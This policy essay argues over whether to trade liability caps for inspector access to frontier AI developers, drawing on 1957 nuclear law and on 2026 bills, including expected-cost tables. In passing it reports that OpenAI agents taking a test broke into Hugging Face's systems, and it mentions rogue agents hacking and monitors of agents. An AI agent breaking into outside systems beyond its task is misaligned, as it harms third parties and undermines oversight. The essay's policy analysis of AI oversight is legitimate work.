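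Such a test examines a model, not the company that built it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, partly because much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the fourth incident at Anthropic supports it. That incident involved an early version of a model, and the evidence was in the company's own records.

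A resident inspector could have asked for those records in January. CAISI would normally begin testing when a developer offered it a model, and a developer that kept its best model for internal use would not have to offer it.

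## Would developers and lawmakers accept such a trade now?

Neither side has much reason to make the trade now. Frontier developers already build and sell their models without a liability cap, and both the Trump administration and leading Democrats in Congress want to keep developers liable for harm. Several bills before Congress in December 2026 would require access to the companies, but published accounts of the bills describe no liability cap in return.

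### Bargaining positions in 1957 and 2026

In 1957 reactor companies needed a federal license and wanted protection from liability. Two companies had threatened to hold back large plants unless they got that protection. Congress could have denied the license and the protection to any company that refused resident inspectors, but it never asked companies to accept them.

Frontier developers in 2026 do not depend on the government in either way. They train and sell models without a liability cap, and no federal law requires them to hold a general license. The danger has not kept them from seeking investors either. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's preliminary prospectus for a public share sale mentions the risk that AI could end the human race. A frontier developer that rejected a trade would carry on as before,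 but a reactor company could not operate in 1957 without accepting the government's terms.

The government does have some influence. California and New York have transparency laws for frontier developers, and IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill that adds independent audits. Federal reviews of new models are voluntary under the June executive order, according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. By December, however, developers may have found it harder to release a model without the government's agreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

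### What a cap would be worth to a developer

A cap is worth little to a company that expects to win in court. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster and q the chance that a court would make the developer pay for it. As before, H is the harm to the public, A the company's assets and C the cap. The developer's expected cost each year is then:

- Under existing law: p × q × min(H, A)
- With a cap and nothing else: p × q × min(H, A, C)
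- With a cap and strict liability: p × min(H, A, C)

The table applies these formulas to the $2 trillion developer from the earlier example, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a cap of $200 billion.

| Chance that a court would make it pay | Existing law | Cap only | Cap and strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $40 million | $200 million |
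| 10% | $100 million | $20 million | $200 million |

A cap alone always helps this developer. A cap combined with strict liability, as Trout proposes, helps only if the developer's chance of losing in court is above 20 percent (the cap divided by the $1 trillion it could otherwise owe). Below that, the developer would do better to refuse. The cap does not help the $50 billion developer, so strict liability would only add to its costs unless that developer was certain to lose in court anyway. These figures leave out legal fees and what a company would pay for certainty, which might be a lot.

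Nobody knows how likely AI developers are to lose liability lawsuits. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while companies are still working out what precautions are reasonable. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thought that courts could sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining the model, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light.

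Developers do face lawsuits, though. Axios counts a dozen against OpenAI that blame ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress and other harm. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked the company to preserve documents about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A new liability law would make a cap more valuable. If the large developer's chance of losing rose from 10 percent to 100 percent, a cap alone would save it $800 million a year instead of $80 million. Lawmakers who wanted to trade liability relief for access would therefore get better terms if they first made developers more liable.

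### The administration prefers liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out a federal liability waiver. On September 15, 2026, he urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). He argued that making developers liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Bessent had imagined on CNBC that AI companies would warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction and ask to be free of liability, and had said, "We will not do that."

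Bessent seems to have overstated what the companies wanted. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked out voluntary standards. The waiver was presumably meant to let rivals cooperate without breaking competition law. It would not stop victims from suing over a disaster. OpenAI had gone further by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

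Extinction is also a poor example for his argument, since nobody would be left to sue. His argument is stronger for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which he called the responsibility of OpenAI's management. A large developer could pay for that kind of damage in full.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Trump would go further and have the Justice Department intervene if models got out of control. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak, and that few court decisions settle whether the developer or the user should pay.

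On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure of a security breach. "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," it said. It added that it would not tolerate delays or inadequate repairs, but did not specify the consequences. The statement offers developers no liability relief and inspectors no access. It also leaves companies to notice incidents and judge whether they are worth reporting, which an inspector would check.

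### Proposals to make developers more liable

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed holding both the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

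This bill would add liability, and the published summaries don't mention access for inspectors. It would also complicate a later trade, because a nuclear-style cap limits compensation to victims and would not protect a company or its managers from prosecution. If managers worried more about prison than about damages, a cap would do little to persuade them to accept inspectors.

On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It too offers developers no relief from liability, and the summaries don't mention access for inspectors. On the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI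 Harms*.

### Proposals to require access

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a text for public comment before a formal bill. A licensed "independent verification organization" would audit large developers every six months. The draft would protect these verifiers from liability, but not the developers they audit.

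The draft House bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This could have overridden the three state laws for frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft therefore offered developers relief from state rules, rather than from lawsuits, in exchange for audits.

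A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

In July the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment and give the verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the company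 and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

These rules cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could not avoid them by delaying a release. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each.

The access is still weaker than that of the NRC's resident inspectors, who work for the government and do not have to request access. Under the July text, the developer would choose and pay the verifier, and victims could sue the verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. The bill is meant to offset this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the license.

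A company that denied its verifier access could owe penalties of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is about a fifth of the average yearly revenue of a company just above the $5 billion threshold. The penalty for failing to register with the Commerce Department would be only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations as the Future of Life Institute's bill. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law to cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

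Senators were separately discussing a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one version, the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the proposal would override state AI laws. A right to ask for proof would give the government only limited access, because the company would choose most of the evidence.

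### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic has drafted a bill too, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as they stayed independent. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

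The department could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. It would first have to convince a federal judge. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development or use.

TechSpot's account mentions no liability cap or other relief from lawsuits, which suggests that at least one leading developer would accept compulsory evaluation without a cap. Anthropic seems to want protection from a sudden or arbitrary shutdown instead. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers some of this protection by making its emergency orders the only way for the executive branch to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But those orders would take effect before a judge reviewed them.

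A company may also propose mild rules to avoid stricter ones, so Anthropic's draft is weak evidence of what it would accept from a resident inspector. The draft is better evidence that developers might want things besides a liability cap in exchange for access.

### November and December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI and set new rules on company liability. President Trump, who has resisted new AI rules, could veto them. But the administration and the Democrats agree that developers should remain liable, so a liability cap would have few obvious supporters in either party.

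According to Hashim and colleagues, there were three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing a model. That would bring AI closer to the position of reactors in 1957, although requiring approval only for release would not by itself stop a company from using a model internally.

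None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In June, Trahan and Obernolte offered developers three years without state laws on model development. Their July bill offered relief only from state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but with no end date. By December that relief had been dropped, and the proposed government powers had grown.

The administration has also begun asking for outside scrutiny without offering anything comparable to a liability cap. The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But a company could keep its most sensitive records from the auditors unless the government sets the terms of their access.

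The table covers relief from lawsuits for developers. It does not count the protection of verifiers or relief from state regulation.

| Measure | Effect on developers' liability | Access to the company | Relief, access or both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9 statement | No relief | Incident reports only | Neither |
| Hawley and Murphy's proposal | Adds liability | None described | Neither |
| CLAIM Act draft | Makes lawsuits easier | None described | Neither |
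| Illinois bill backed by OpenAI | Limits liability | None described | Relief |
| Great American AI Act draft | No relief | Audits by licensed verifiers | Access |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No relief | Records, staff and systems | Access |
| December's three bills | No relief described | Evaluations of advanced models | Access |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | No relief described | Proof of precautions on request | Limited access |
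| Anthropic's draft bill | No relief described | Registered evaluators | Access |

### The case for offering a cap

A trade could give inspectors access to internal systems that voluntary arrangements do not provide. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic, but the company dropped one planned check partway through and can still require some redactions. A developer whose liability cap depended on cooperating with inspectors would lose that valuable protection if it shut them out.

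The cap's value again depends on the courts. If the $2 trillion developer were certain to lose in court, losing the cap would cost it $800 million a year, more than twice the FRONTIER Act's yearly penalty for denying access. At a 10 percent chance of losing in court, it would cost $80 million, much less than the penalty. Losing the cap would cost more than the penalty only if the chance of losing in court were above about 46 percent.

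Giving inspectors access can also increase a company's liability. An inspector's report that managers ignored a warning would help victims prove negligence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from public records requests but has no rule keeping them out of court. Developers might therefore write less down, or involve lawyers in every conversation with an inspector. A liability cap would reduce developers' fear of such evidence and might make their staff more candid.

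The political argument for the trade is that companies might help pass a law that gave them something. Congress has been slow to act without their support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In 1957 Senator Anderson got his safety provisions passed by attaching them to a liability bill that the AEC wanted. Lawmakers might attach a right of inspection to an AI liability cap in the same way.

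However, a cap would also need an act of Congress, because neither inspectors nor the White House can cancel a victim's right to sue under state law. A trade might attract more votes from lawmakers close to the industry but lose the votes of those who agree with Bessent or Trahan about liability.

### The case against paying for access

The government can require access, and can license verifiers, without offering developers a liability cap in return. The NRC gave reactor owners nothing extra when it made them provide offices and access for resident inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would likewise make developers open their records and systems as a condition of doing business, with daily fines if they refused. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensing verifiers, instead of writing technical standards into the law, would let oversight adapt as models change.

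Granting developers a liability cap in exchange for accepting inspectors would also leave victims or taxpayers to bear the uncovered loss. The cap would weaken the largest developers' incentive to be careful, so the trade would improve safety only if inspectors more than made up for that.

A liability cap is a clumsy way to address developers' fear that inspection will produce evidence against them. Congress could keep an inspector's interview notes out of private lawsuits while still letting victims obtain the company's own records. This would protect honest conversations with inspectors without limiting what the company owed if it caused a disaster. Congress could also grant the waiver Amodei requested for safety conversations, or require prompt court review of any order to stop a model. These concessions would hurt victims much less than a cap, and developers have asked for something like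 them.

Waiting for compulsory access is risky because Congress may never require it. LegiScan's record of the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925*, lists the introduced version as pending in committee. While the bills are pending, outsiders see only what each developer allows. A temporary trade might be worth considering if Congress repeatedly failed to require access. Any such trade should expire on a fixed date, unlike a reactor's liability cap.
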